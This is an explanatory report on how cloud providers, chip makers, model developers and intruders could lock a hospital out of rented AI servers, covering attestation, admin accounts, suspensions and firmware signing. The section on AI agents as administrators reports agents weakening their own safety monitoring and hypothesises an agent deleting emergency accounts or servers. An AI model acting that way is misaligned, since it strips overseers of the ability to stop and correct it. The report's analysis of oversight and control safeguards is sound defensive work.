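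If the hospital makes its keys conditional on attestation, it gives the chip makers a direct means of locking it out, which they otherwise lack. They could use it to refuse new starts, but not to halt anything already running. NVIDIA's cloud verifier receives the customer's IP address and certificates that uniquely identify each accelerator. NVIDIA says it uses this information to provide the service and for security and troubleshooting, and deletes it when no longer needed. This information could presumably help NVIDIA carry out an order to refuse a particular customer.

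### When the developer writes the policy

In the earlier examples, the hospital could decrypt its copy of the weights with its own key. Developers of the most valuable models are often unwilling to hand over a copy that the customer can decrypt. NVIDIA has published a design that lets these developers keep "exclusive control of model weights" even when the model runs on the customer's premises.

Suppose the hospital accepts this design on its 100 rented servers. The developer builds and signs the image, encrypts the weights under its own wrapping key, and writes the release policy. The hospital receives files it cannot open, but it decides which patient data goes into the model, where the answers go and what the logs may contain.

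The developer can now refuse to let a server start. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* includes a test in which the developer disables the key. The system passes if decryption then fails at start-up and the service "does not run with stale access". With weekly restarts, disabling the key would stop all 100 servers within a week, and the developer wouldn't need to contact the cloud provider or the hospital.

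The hospital also loses some control of its own machines. Under the same tests, attempts to log in or attach debugging tools must either fail or go through an emergency procedure that doesn't expose the model or its keys. If the hospital's engineers find a fault in the model service, they have to wait for the developer to supply a new image. This is a partial lockout by the definition used here, and the hospital has agreed to it in advance.

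Patient data is also somewhat exposed. The cloud provider cannot read it in memory, but it passes through software that the developer wrote. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists dangers that the design does not prevent, including a malicious image from the model provider and an application that records what users send. An attestation report confirms only that the approved software is running, so it does not protect patient data if that software copies prompts.

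The hospital can limit this danger by blocking the machine's connections to unapproved addresses. It can also ask to see the source code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that the compiled program may differ from the source, and recommend a reproducible build, in which any two parties that compile the same source get identical files. The hospital could then compile the program itself and check that the program's measurements match those in the policy.

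### When the hospital writes the policy

The hospital can control the policy itself if it uses a model with published weights, or if its licence lets it have an unencrypted copy. It then builds the image, encrypts the weights under its own key K, and runs the key service. NVIDIA documents this arrangement with Trustee, an open-source verifier and key service that the customer sets up in an environment it trusts. In NVIDIA's instructions, Trustee passes the accelerator's evidence to NVIDIA's cloud verifier.

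The developer now has no part in a start. It could withhold new versions, but the hospital could go on running the old one.

| Power | Developer writes the policy | Hospital writes the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Read the weights | Developer | Hospital, and the developer from its own copy |
| Approve a change to the software | Developer | Hospital |
| Refuse the data key | Developer | Hospital |
| Refuse a machine | Cloud provider | Cloud provider |
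| Refuse to vouch for the chips | Intel and NVIDIA | Intel and NVIDIA |
| Halt a running server directly | Cloud provider; hospital, through the management plane | The same |

With this method, D goes only to a machine running software that the hospital has approved. This gives the hospital more control than the external key store did, because AWS's storage service held D unencrypted for a time under that arrangement.

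The hospital could also rely more on a model service that requests the key every ten minutes, because the provider could no longer alter the program to skip the check. An altered image would produce different measurements, so the hospital's key service would not release the data key to it, and the hardware protects the program from changes while it runs. The hospital could then halt its servers within ten minutes by withholding the key, without the provider's help.

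A developer that wrote the policy could build in the same check. If it then disabled the key in a dispute over an unpaid bill, the hospital's servers might stop ten minutes later instead of at the next restart. A hospital negotiating such a licence should therefore ask how often the software renews its permission and who can refuse it.

In both versions, more services have to work at the same time. If the provider's management plane, the key service, the verifier and the source of reference values are each available 99.9 percent of the time and fail independently, all four are available together about 99.6 percent of the time (0.999<sup>4</sup>). During the other 35 hours or so a year, the hospital could not replace a failed server. The two organisations could also share control of the policy so that neither could change it alone, but a disagreement could then delay an urgent update.

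### Confidential AI services in use

Google uses these methods in Private AI Compute, a service that runs its Gemini models on users' personal data. The service relies on Google's own TPU accelerators and a trusted execution environment in AMD processors, according to The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025). Google says that only attested software runs on the trusted servers, that administrators cannot access that software, and that the servers check one another's attestation before exchanging user data.

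Google develops the model, runs the cloud and designs the accelerators. Releasing keys only to approved hardware and software can protect a user's data from a curious employee or an intruder on Google's network. But Google decides which software is approved, and the arrangement doesn't give the user any say over whether the service keeps running.

Cohere, which develops language models for businesses, divides the roles a little more in its Model Vault Encrypted service. Intel's verification service checks the machines, according to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*. Cohere's *Security Model* says the design is meant to prevent both the infrastructure provider and Cohere from reading customers' prompts or the model's responses during processing. An outside verifier makes it harder for Cohere to approve its own servers falsely, but the customer then depends on Intel as well as on Cohere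 and its infrastructure provider.

Anthropic has described its work on confidential inference as research and development. *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* gives the security of the company's model weights as one of two main reasons for adopting the technology. Developers have a commercial interest in it unrelated to customers' privacy, because it lets them run a model on somebody else's hardware and still keep the weights secret.

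Regulators might also want to see attestation reports. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes extending attestation from single chips to a whole data centre, and combining it with tamper-evident cameras and access controls that outsiders could verify. An AI company could then show an auditor that it was running a particular model with particular safeguards, without revealing the weights. Aarne says much of the technology exists but nobody has standardised it, so governments cannot yet require it. Such a system would let a regulator check what was running, but the regulator could stop it only if the release policy also required the regulator's approval.

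### The cost in speed

In measurements from 2025 and 2026, the protection mostly reduced speed by less than 10 percent. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) found that NVIDIA's H100, a Hopper-generation accelerator, processed 4 to 8 percent less text per second with the protection on. The loss shrank as the accelerator handled more requests at once and as inputs got longer. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same pattern on the H200, a later Hopper chip.

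Results on Blackwell vary much more with the software. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares models run on the same server with the protection on and off. The performance loss was 1 to 3 percent with well-configured software and 30 to 40 percent with standard software and settings. Training on eight accelerators lost 10 to 13 percent, all of it from encrypting the traffic between them. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, a vendor with an interest in showing that the loss is small, although they also published the larger losses.

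The researchers traced most of the avoidable slowdown to the way software sends work to an accelerator. Each instruction to begin a piece of work took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. Generating a single word can take many such instructions. In a test with 181 of them per step, the protected machine took 2.41 times as long as the unprotected one. When the software recorded the whole sequence and sent it as a single instruction, the protected machine took only 1.04 times as long.

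NVIDIA's own tests on the newer B300 showed performance losses of 1.0 to 7.5 percent, depending on input length and the number of simultaneous requests. NVIDIA advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance, which is fair for its better results but optimistic for a busy service with short inputs.

The hospital would need about 103 servers instead of 100 to make up for a 3 percent loss, about 108 for a 7.5 percent loss, and about 154 if badly configured software caused a 35 percent loss. These figures exclude server start-up time. Asad and Grunseid did not measure attestation or start-up, and NVIDIA measured steady operation, so the hospital would have to test for itself how quickly it could replace a failed machine.

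### Physical attacks and other weaknesses

NVIDIA's documents differ somewhat on how much physical protection customers should expect. Nertney and Mandakolathur say the design protects against basic physical attacks, such as attaching a device that monitors the connections between chips, but not sophisticated ones. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists physical attacks as out of scope.

In October 2025, researchers led by Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called *TEE.fail*. With physical access to a server, they extracted secret keys from the trusted execution environments of current Intel and AMD processors, including keys that Intel machines use to sign attestation reports. They also showed that stolen attestation keys could undermine NVIDIA's protection, which depends on the processor's protection. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to prevent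 physical attacks of this kind.

Somebody with a stolen attestation key can forge a report from a machine that has no protection, and the key service will send that machine the data key. Once the thief has the data key, refusing it to other machines doesn't stop the thief from decrypting a copy of the weights. Stealing the attestation key requires access to the hardware, so remote hackers are less of a risk than the cloud provider, its technicians and any government that can send people into the data centre. These are among the parties that a hospital would most want the technology to exclude.

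Outsiders also struggle to examine the accelerators. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieces the design together from fragmented and incomplete documents, because only the operating system's driver module is open source. The paper tests that module for weaknesses and offers reasoned speculation about parts the researchers couldn't test. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA.

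Some weaknesses come from the customer's own policy. If the hospital finds a flaw in its image and replaces it, the old image still produces a valid report with measurements that the key service recognises. An attacker could start the old image, exploit the flaw and take the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise customers to remove a retired image's access to the key immediately. If the hospital did so before all its servers had moved to the new image, the remaining servers could not restart.

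### What the provider can still stop

NVIDIA's protection, like Intel's TDX, does nothing to keep the system running. The platform operator can still turn off the power, block the network or refuse to launch the machine, so NVIDIA describes the operator as "trusted for availability".

If the provider blocks the network, the model stays loaded but the doctors cannot reach it, and service can resume when the connection returns. If the provider cuts the power, the keys protecting the memory are lost. The hospital then loses any work it had not saved elsewhere, and needs a new attestation and a new key release before it can continue.

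Stronger secrecy can make such an interruption worse. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a RAND report that calls for generating and storing the encryption key inside the trusted execution environment for models that would be very dangerous in the wrong hands. Some of these environments have no permanent storage, so the key service would have to keep running and hold the key in encrypted memory. If that were the only copy, a provider that switched off the machine would destroy the key, and nobody could decrypt the stored weights again.

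## Administrator accounts and the management plane

A provider can stop a customer's servers without cutting the power, using an ordinary management-plane command that the customer's own administrators use all the time. The software checks only that the sender has signed in and has permission. Anyone who gains control of the hospital's most powerful account can therefore stop all 100 servers and keep the hospital's staff from starting them again, even without access to the encryption keys or the chips.

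### The hierarchy of a cloud account

Every AWS account starts with a root user, who signs in with the email address and password used to open the account and has full control of everything in it. Microsoft's closest equivalent is the Global Administrator, the highest role in a customer's directory (the list of its users, groups and programs). A Global Administrator does not control the customer's Azure machines by default, but can take control of all of them by changing one setting.

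Both companies advise customers to use these identities only for the few tasks that need them. For everyday work, the customer creates delegated roles with narrower permissions. One engineer at the hospital might be allowed to restart servers but not delete them, while another can change the network rules. The permission to grant permissions needs the closest monitoring, since a person who has it can usually get the rest.

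Programs also sign in, using service identities. The hospital's program for replacing failed servers needs one so that it can request a new machine, even at three in the morning. A program can't confirm a login on a phone, so whoever takes over the program gets its permissions.

Emergency accounts, also known as break-glass accounts, let administrators in when normal sign-in fails. If the hospital's staff sign in to Azure through the hospital's own login server and that server breaks, no administrator can reach Azure to repair the connection. Microsoft recommends at least two emergency accounts that exist only in its cloud, hold the Global Administrator role permanently and don't belong to any one person. The hospital might keep each account's login device in a different safe. The exceptions that let these accounts work when everything else has failed would also help a thief.

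A hospital network may well have several AWS accounts, perhaps one for each hospital, under a parent called the management account. The management account can set limits that apply even to the root users of the accounts below it.

| Identity | Example at the hospital | What it can stop | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service identity | Program that replaces failed servers | Whatever its permissions cover | Any administrator who can change its permissions |
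| Delegated role | Engineer who looks after the servers | The machines in that engineer's charge | A top administrator |
| Root user or Global Administrator | Head of IT | Every machine and user in the account | The parent account, on AWS; another Global Administrator, on Azure; the provider |
| Emergency account | Login devices in two safes | The same as a Global Administrator | Another Global Administrator; the provider |
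| Cloud provider | AWS or Microsoft | The whole account | A court or government with authority over the provider |

### The shortest route to lockout

Suppose an intruder phones the hospital's help desk, poses as a senior administrator who has lost a phone, and persuades the help desk to reset the login. With that one Global Administrator account, the intruder could do the following:

1. Create a second administrator account, so that losing the first no longer matters.
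2. Remove every other administrator's role, including those of the emergency accounts.
3. Reset the staff's passwords and end their sessions.

A script could probably do all of this within a few minutes. The hospital could no longer administer the model service, but the doctors might not notice, because it would keep answering them. The intruder could then stop the servers immediately or wait for a better moment. Disabling the hospital's wrapping key would be a much slower way to stop the servers.

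Removing an administrator's role does not always end that person's access immediately. When an administrator signs in, the identity system issues a token, a temporary credential that many services accept until it expires, often after about an hour. A locked-out engineer might have time to reverse the changes before then, but an intruder whom the operator has just removed might also still have access.

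Many organisations use one directory for their cloud machines, email and chat. A lockout can then also cut staff off from the email and chat they need to organise a response. To recover, the hospital would have to convince Microsoft that it was the real customer and that the person now in control of the account was not. Microsoft's support staff would therefore decide who the administrator was, even though Microsoft had no part in the dispute.

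External keys don't prevent deletion, because deleting a server or a disk requires no decryption and the management plane never contacts the hospital's HSM. An intruder could delete the encrypted disks and their backups, leaving nothing for the hospital's key to decrypt. AWS offers a defence against this called S3 Object Lock. In its strictest mode, nobody, not even the root user, can delete a stored file before a date the customer has set. The only exception AWS documents is closing the whole account.

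### Suspension by the provider

When the provider suspends an account, everybody in the customer's hierarchy loses access. The emergency accounts stop working too, because they are with the same provider. They protect the hospital from its own mistakes and from some intruders, but not from a suspension by AWS or Microsoft.

A suspension can leave the data intact. When a customer cancels an Azure subscription, which groups machines and services under one bill, Azure shuts down the virtual machines, makes the storage read-only and keeps the data for a time before deleting it. A suspension by Microsoft can have much the same effect. The customer can resume work if Microsoft lifts the suspension before deleting the data.

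### Limits on the provider's own staff

Providers restrict what their employees can do, mostly to protect customers' data. Microsoft sells an option called Customer Lockbox, which requires support engineers to get a customer's approval before seeing its data. A request lapses if the customer doesn't answer in time. Google's Access Approval works similarly. Microsoft's procedure has exceptions for major emergencies and for legal demands for data, so a customer can't use it to block a government's demand. For its European cloud, Microsoft also offers a control called Data Guardian and access logs designed to reveal tampering.

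AWS designed its Nitro servers so that its engineers have no way to log in to them. It hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to review the design in late 2022. NCC Group examined specific claims, including AWS's commitments on staff logins and administrative interfaces, and found "no gaps in the Nitro System that would compromise these security claims".

This is good evidence about the design, but an architecture review examines how a system is meant to work, and NCC Group did not inspect every server that AWS runs. The review also predates many of the accelerators now in use. Another claim on the list was that the hosts run only software that has passed through AWS's authorised release process. That would stop a rogue employee from installing a program on the hospital's servers, but AWS itself controls the release process and could change the software.

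None of the claims concerned keeping customers' machines running. The employees who suspend accounts may work in billing, fraud prevention or the legal department, and they do not need to log in to a server or see a customer's data. A suspension would not trigger a Lockbox request for the hospital's approval, because nobody would be asking to read its data.

### Google's deletion of UniSuper's private cloud

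In May 2024, Google accidentally deleted a large part of the computing systems of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund. UniSuper had not requested the deletion. It used Google Cloud VMware Engine, which provides each customer with a private cloud of reserved machines running VMware software.

Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) traces the mistake to early 2023, when Google's staff set up one of UniSuper's private clouds with an internal tool and left a parameter blank. The system then gave the private cloud a fixed one-year term, a default that nobody knew about at the time. When the year ended, the system deleted it automatically. UniSuper received no warning, because Google sent warnings only before deletions that customers had requested.

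UniSuper lost access on 2 May and came back online on 15 May, according to TechSpot. Staff at both companies worked around the clock for several of those days to rebuild the private cloud, restore its network and security settings, and recover the applications and data.

The accounts differ on how much Google deleted. A week into the outage, iTnews' *UniSuper's Google Cloud environment was deleted* quoted a joint statement from the two companies that described the deletion of UniSuper's "private cloud subscription". UniSuper had said that it lost both its primary and secondary systems, and TechSpot reported that the backups had gone too. Google later said that the deletion affected only one of several private clouds, which was spread across two zones, and that backups in its storage service in the same region survived and helped with the recovery. Google had a reason to make the incident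 sound small, but its account is the most specific, and losing a private cloud that spanned two zones would explain why the primary and secondary systems failed together.

Storing a second copy in another zone protects a customer against a fire or a power cut, but UniSuper lost its machines in both zones to one automatic command. The surviving backups were in a separate Google service that the command did not reach, and UniSuper also had backup software from another company. For the hospital, a copy with a different provider would be safer still, because it would survive the closure of the entire account.

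Google has since retired the tool, checked its other private clouds for the same fault and changed the deletion procedure. The company says that no similar incident had happened before.

### The International Criminal Court prosecutor's email

The case that most alarmed European governments involved one user's mailbox. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), after the court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister. Under the order, anyone who gave Khan "financial, material, or technological support" risked fines and prison.

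Microsoft supplied the court's email. *Trump's sanctions on ICC's chief prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (Quell, Associated Press, 15 May 2025) cited court staff who said that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. *Europe's Growing Fear* (New York Times, 2025) also reported that Microsoft had suspended the account, and dated the suspension to soon after the February order.

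Microsoft disputes part of this. In a statement to Danish media, it said it had been in touch with the ICC "throughout the process that resulted in the disconnection ..." and had at no point ceased or suspended its services to the court. It did not say in the statement who disconnected the official. According to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, repeated the denial to journalists but would not describe the circumstances, and the court also declined to comment.

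Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, went further in testimony to British MPs in February 2026 (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). He said that the court had decided to cut Khan off, and that the ICC can switch its own users on and off, just as Parliament's IT department can. One MP objected that Microsoft had been obliged to follow the sanctions, and that Khan had lost his account for that reason. Milward replied "We did", then repeated that the choice was the court's.

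An administrator at the court could have disabled the mailbox in the court's own directory, or Microsoft could have disabled it through its control of the service. The public evidence does not show which happened, and Lawfare, an American legal-analysis site, reasonably describes the case as an ambiguous precedent. Microsoft's denial that it suspended services to the ICC could be accurate in either case, since the court's other users kept their accounts. Even if a court administrator disabled the mailbox, the court may have had little choice if it feared that Microsoft would otherwise withdraw more services.

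Microsoft later changed its policy. It told the New York Times that it had made the original decision in consultation with the court (Satariano and Smialek, 2025). According to heise online, which cites the German magazine WirtschaftsWoche, one legal view is that Microsoft only supplies a technical platform, so its customers must decide which employees may use it. *European leaders worry they're too reliant on U.S. tech* reports that Microsoft did not shut down the email of four of the court's judges when the United States sanctioned them in June 2025. The court nevertheless planned to replace Microsoft's software with openDesk, an open-source alternative, according to Scottish Legal News' *ICC to ditch Microsoft following US sanctions*.

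A rule that leaves decisions about individual users to the customer is less helpful when the customer itself is the target of sanctions. Gore-Langton's *Trump administration sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026) reported on 9 October that the United States had announced sanctions on the whole International Criminal Court for the first time. According to the Asser Institute's *US sanctions against the ICC* (2026), a court official had recently said that over 90 percent of the court's work at the start of 2025 relied directly or indirectly on American companies.

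The court kept access to its software because the US Treasury issued a licence on the same day. Sputnik's *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of a report in the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant, says the licence has no fixed end date and lets American IT companies continue to supply and maintain the court's business software. The court's access now depends on an exemption from the government that imposed the sanctions.

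### Nayara Energy

Microsoft's suspension of Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner under European sanctions, affected a whole company instead of one user. Staff lost email and Microsoft's Teams chat and meeting service, and Nayara turned to the Indian company Rediff for a temporary replacement, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*.

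The Delhi High Court issued notice of Nayara's lawsuit to Microsoft on 28 July 2025. Microsoft had restored the services by Wednesday 30 July, shortly before the court was due to hear the case. Nayara then withdrew its petition, according to Thyagarajan's *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of* dates the cut-off to a Monday. The outage lasted about two days if that was 28 July, or about nine if it was the previous Monday.

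Nayara had called the suspension "abrupt and unilateral" and argued that neither Indian nor American law justified it. In the statement quoted in IANS's *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case* (2025), Microsoft did not answer that point, but said it was committed to its customers in India and was in talks with the European Union about continued service for Nayara. The timing suggests that the lawsuit hastened the restoration, though those talks may have mattered as much.

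Nayara said afterwards that its data was intact. Microsoft had only suspended access, so restoring the service took far less work than at UniSuper, where engineers had to rebuild the systems from backups. But Nayara had to wait for Microsoft to reverse its decision, whereas Google cooperated fully with UniSuper from the start.

### The Israeli military unit

In September 2025 Microsoft withdrew services from a customer on its own judgement, without citing a government order. The Guardian had reported on 6 August that a unit of the Israeli military was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft announced a review on 15 August and told employees about the decision on 25 September, 50 days after the article.

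In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith explained to employees that Microsoft had disabled particular defence ministry subscriptions and the cloud storage and AI services in them. The ministry's other subscriptions stayed open, and Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel continued. The company had told the ministry of its decision and discussed with it how to ensure compliance with the terms of service, which prohibit mass surveillance of civilians.

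Smith said Microsoft had not looked at any of the ministry's content. The reviewers used the company's own business records, such as financial statements and internal messages, and found evidence about the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain because of its privacy commitments to customers.

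Microsoft was therefore able to stop the services without reading the data. Encryption could have hidden the recordings from Microsoft, but the company would still have known how much storage the customer was renting and which AI services it was paying for. The hospital's provider has similar records. It could use them to identify the hospital's 100 servers and shut them down, though they would not reveal a patient's diagnosis.

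Smith's message did not mention any plan to restore the services. In June, Davies and Abraham (2026) reported in *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* that Microsoft had completed the inquiry and that its "factual findings remain the same". The company promised stricter reviews before it signs contracts with national security agencies, and further reviews when political conditions or the scope of a project change. A national security customer could therefore lose a service because of how it uses that service, even if it has paid its bills and no government has intervened.

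### AI agents as administrators

Companies increasingly give AI agents (models that carry out tasks by using other software) permission to manage cloud systems. An agent usually signs in with a service identity, and the management plane handles its commands like those from any other account. If the hospital let an agent replace failed servers, the agent could mistake healthy servers for failed ones and delete them, perhaps all 100 before an engineer read the first alert.

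An agent that can change permissions is more dangerous because it could remove the access of people who would otherwise stop it. It could do this without trying to escape control. An agent told to tidy up unused accounts might well delete the emergency accounts because nobody has signed in to them for a year. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

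Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in the same month that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or come under somebody else's control. He also argued that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task (The Next Web, *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*, 2026). The advice is sound, although Microsoft sells software for managing such permissions and stands to gain if companies follow it.

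To follow it, the hospital would have to keep the agent's permissions separate from the means of stopping the agent. The agent's identity should not be able to alter its own role, the logs or any administrator's account. The hospital could also require two administrators to approve deletions above a certain number. Whoever has authority to stop the agent needs to be able to halt the machine it runs on as well as withdraw its credentials, because a token the agent already holds may work for another hour.

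Those commands also go through the management plane. If the hospital lost its administrator accounts, the agent's service identity could remain valid. The agent would then keep creating and deleting servers, and the hospital would have to ask the cloud provider to stop it.

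## Firmware, security updates and vendor signing keys

A management-plane command can start a server only if the server's firmware works and the hardware accepts it as genuine. The companies that sign the firmware hold the private signing keys for updates, though they have no administrator account at the hospital. The hospital would need different chips to use another signer.

### The start-up chain

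An AI server starts in stages, and most stages check the next one before handing over to it. On one of the hospital's servers, the order is roughly this:

1. When a technician connects the power, a small separate computer called the management controller starts first. It has its own processor and network connection, and it stays on while the main server is off. The cloud provider uses it to turn the server on, restart it or install firmware from a distance.
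2. The main processor starts. The manufacturer has fixed a public key, or the hash of one, permanently in the hardware. The processor uses it to check the signature on the first piece of firmware, and goes no further if the check fails.
3. The firmware sets up the memory and checks the boot loader, a short program that loads the operating system. Most servers and PCs do this with a standard called Secure Boot, which compares the boot loader's signature with a list of approved signers.
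4. The boot loader checks the operating system and starts it.
5. Each accelerator makes a similar check of its own firmware, using a key that NVIDIA chose.
6. The operating system loads the driver, the program through which other software sends work to the accelerators. The model service can then start.

If the hospital rents virtual machines, the provider runs this chain on the physical server, and each virtual machine then runs a software imitation of the third and fourth steps. A fault in the accelerator's firmware can leave a server that turns on normally but is useless for AI.

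Several companies can hold Secure Boot keys for the same machine. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* describes a hierarchy with a platform key at the top, which the hardware manufacturer typically owns, and one or more key enrolment keys below it, one of which is often Microsoft's. Anyone with a key enrolment key can change two lists, one of signatures the machine allows and one of signatures it must reject. Microsoft supplies the updates to the second list, so it could stop a particular boot loader from starting on machines that have its key once they received the new list, usually through an ordinary software update.

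### Downgrades, expiry and revocation

A signature check doesn't block old firmware with a known flaw, because the vendor signed that version too. Suppose NVIDIA fixes a flaw in version 11 by releasing version 12. Version 11 still has a valid signature, so an attacker who could reinstall it could exploit the flaw again.

Manufacturers can prevent this by having the device store a minimum version number and refuse any lower version. Some devices record the number in tiny fuses that the device burns one at a time, so that nobody, including the manufacturer, can lower it again. This protection also restricts honest users. If version 12 crashes under the hospital's workload, the provider can't go back to version 11 and has to wait for version 13.

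A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular company, and it normally expires on a set date. Firmware often ignores that date because a server that is just starting can't confirm that its clock is right. After the date, the company should no longer sign new software with the old key, but a machine may still accept software the company signed earlier.

Revocation is harsher. Someone with the authority adds a certificate or a single program to the list of things the machine must reject. A blocked program that is already running keeps running, but it fails the check at the next start.

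### The expiry of Microsoft's 2011 certificates

Microsoft's 2011 Secure Boot certificates began to expire in June 2026. The certificate for its key enrolment key expired on 24 June, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft Clarifies June 2026 Secure Boot Deadline as Certificate Expiration Nears*. Microsoft had been replacing the 2011 certificates with ones from 2023. Most devices received these automatically, but some also needed a firmware update.

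Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) told customers in February that devices that missed the deadline would "still start and operate normally" and keep installing standard Windows updates. They would stop receiving new protection for the early part of start-up, including updates to Windows Boot Manager, the program that starts Windows. Microsoft's *Refreshing the root of trust* (2026) added that newer operating systems, firmware or hardware may eventually fail to load on these devices.

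Microsoft wrote all of this before the certificates expired, so it is a forecast, though one consistent with how Secure Boot works. If Microsoft had put the 2011 certificates on the rejection list instead of letting them expire, a machine whose boot loader had only the old signature would have failed at its next start.

The expiry cuts off future fixes rather than shutting machines down. A hospital server that missed the new certificates would work much the same on 25 June as on 23 June. But if someone found a new flaw in the boot loader months later, Microsoft could no longer deliver the repair to that server.

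### A flaw in management controllers

The management controller is an attractive target because it can restart or reprogram a server without the operating system's help. In March 2025 the firmware security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, AMI's controller software, that could let an attacker get past the login over a network without a password. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* gives the flaw's severity as 10.0, the highest score on the usual scale, and notes that controller firmware has full access to the system's resources but is outside the operating system's control.

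On 25 June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2025), added the flaw to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. It was the first management-controller flaw in the catalogue, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*.

An intruder who controlled the hospital's management controllers could turn off all 100 servers, or damage their firmware so that they would not start again. Having its wrapping key safe in its HSM and its administrator accounts intact would not help the hospital. In a rented data centre, the provider owns the controllers, so the hospital could not install the fix itself and might not know whether anyone had.

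NIST's entry for the flaw, *CVE-2024-54085*, includes CISA's instruction to apply the vendor's remedy or "discontinue use of the product if mitigations are unavailable". The deadline was 16 July, three weeks after the listing. Such instructions bind US federal agencies but not hospitals. An agency whose supplier had no fix ready would have had to take its servers out of service, even though no one had sent them a command to stop. AMI sells its software to server makers, which adapt it for their own machines, so a customer could be waiting for both AMI and the server maker.

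Removing the controllers isn't realistic. Maity (2026), AMI's chief executive, argues in *The 5-Headed Hydra of AI Data Center Control* that operators must be able to reach every machine when its main software has failed or an attacker has taken it over. Maity has a commercial interest in this view because AMI sells controller software, but without remote access a provider would have to send a technician to each frozen server.

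### How control of updates becomes control of operation

A vendor's most direct method is to sign and ship firmware that changes something the firmware controls, such as the accelerator's speed, its power limits or whether it accepts work at all. The design allows this, and a badly tested update could disable a chip by accident. It is speculation that a vendor would do this on purpose to a customer's AI accelerators, and there appears to be no public case of it. The provider would also have to install the update. Providers generally test new firmware on a few machines first, which would catch an update that failed immediately but not one written to fail on a later date.

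A vendor can also withhold security fixes. The servers keep running, but each newly published flaw makes them riskier, until a regulator, an insurer or the hospital's own security staff decides that they must be shut down. Withholding a fix from just one customer is difficult because vendors commonly issue the same signed file for all chips of a given type, so a copy obtained from another customer would usually pass the signature check. Withholding fixes is more effective when the vendor stops making them altogether, as companies routinely do for old products.

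The third method is to declare old firmware versions untrusted. This can lock out the operator if a key service releases the data key only after attestation, because a server with outdated firmware then starts normally but can't decrypt the model. Without that condition, a server can keep running its present firmware. NVIDIA publishes the reference values for its firmware, so it could reject an old version by withdrawing that version's values.

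### A timeline for the hospital

Suppose the hospital's key service requires a pass from NVIDIA's verifier, the provider installs the firmware, and each of the 100 servers restarts once a week, with the restarts spread evenly. The dates below and NVIDIA's decision to reject the old version are invented.

| Day | Event | Servers answering doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | NVIDIA announces a flaw in accelerator firmware version 11 and releases version 12 | 100 |
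| 7 | The provider begins testing version 12 and schedules the installation for day 42 | 100 |
| 30 | NVIDIA raises the minimum, and its verifier begins to fail version 11 | 100 |
| 31 | The first servers to restart fail attestation and receive no data key | 86 |
| 33 | The hospital's engineers find the cause | 57 |
| 37 | The last server restarts | 0 |
| 42 | The provider installs version 12 | The service begins to recover |

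The doctors would lose access to the model for five days, although nobody had ordered a shutdown and every company had acted for a defensible reason. A hostile decision to reject version 11 would look the same to the hospital.

On day 33 the engineers could cancel all further restarts. That would keep 57 servers in use with a publicly known vulnerability in their firmware, and the hospital could not replace any that failed. The hospital could accept version 11 for another two weeks if it writes its own release policy and runs its own verifier from stored reference values. If the model developer writes the policy, the hospital has to ask the developer to allow this. The provider could also install the update early and accept the risk that it is only half-tested.

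If the model service instead renewed its permission every ten minutes, and each renewal required a fresh attestation, all 100 servers would stop on day 30, within ten minutes of the change.

The provider might get some warning from Fleet Intelligence, an NVIDIA service that monitors accelerators. NVIDIA says the service uses the same verifier to check firmware on Blackwell and Vera Rubin accelerators, daily or on demand. By day 31 the dashboard would probably show failures across the whole fleet while most of the servers were still working. Cloud tenants can also use the service, so the hospital could watch for these failures itself if the provider let it install the monitoring program.

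### China's questions and NVIDIA's denial

Firmware and attestation give NVIDIA indirect influence over chips it has sold. A backdoor, which is a hidden way into a system, would give it direct influence. In 2025 China's Cyberspace Administration summoned NVIDIA to explain whether the H20, an AI accelerator it sells in China, had a backdoor, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, says Nvidia*. The summons came after the United States lifted its restrictions on exports of the chip.

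NVIDIA denied having built either. That August, its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., argued in the company's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that a kill switch would itself be a vulnerability. Anyone who found or stole the means of using it could disable hospital scanners, air-traffic systems and data centres at once, and the owners could not remove a flaw built into the hardware. Reber compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

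Reber's example was the Clipper chip, a 1993 American encryption device with a built-in way for the government to decrypt messages. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it, and Reber argued that the mere existence of government access had undermined users' confidence.

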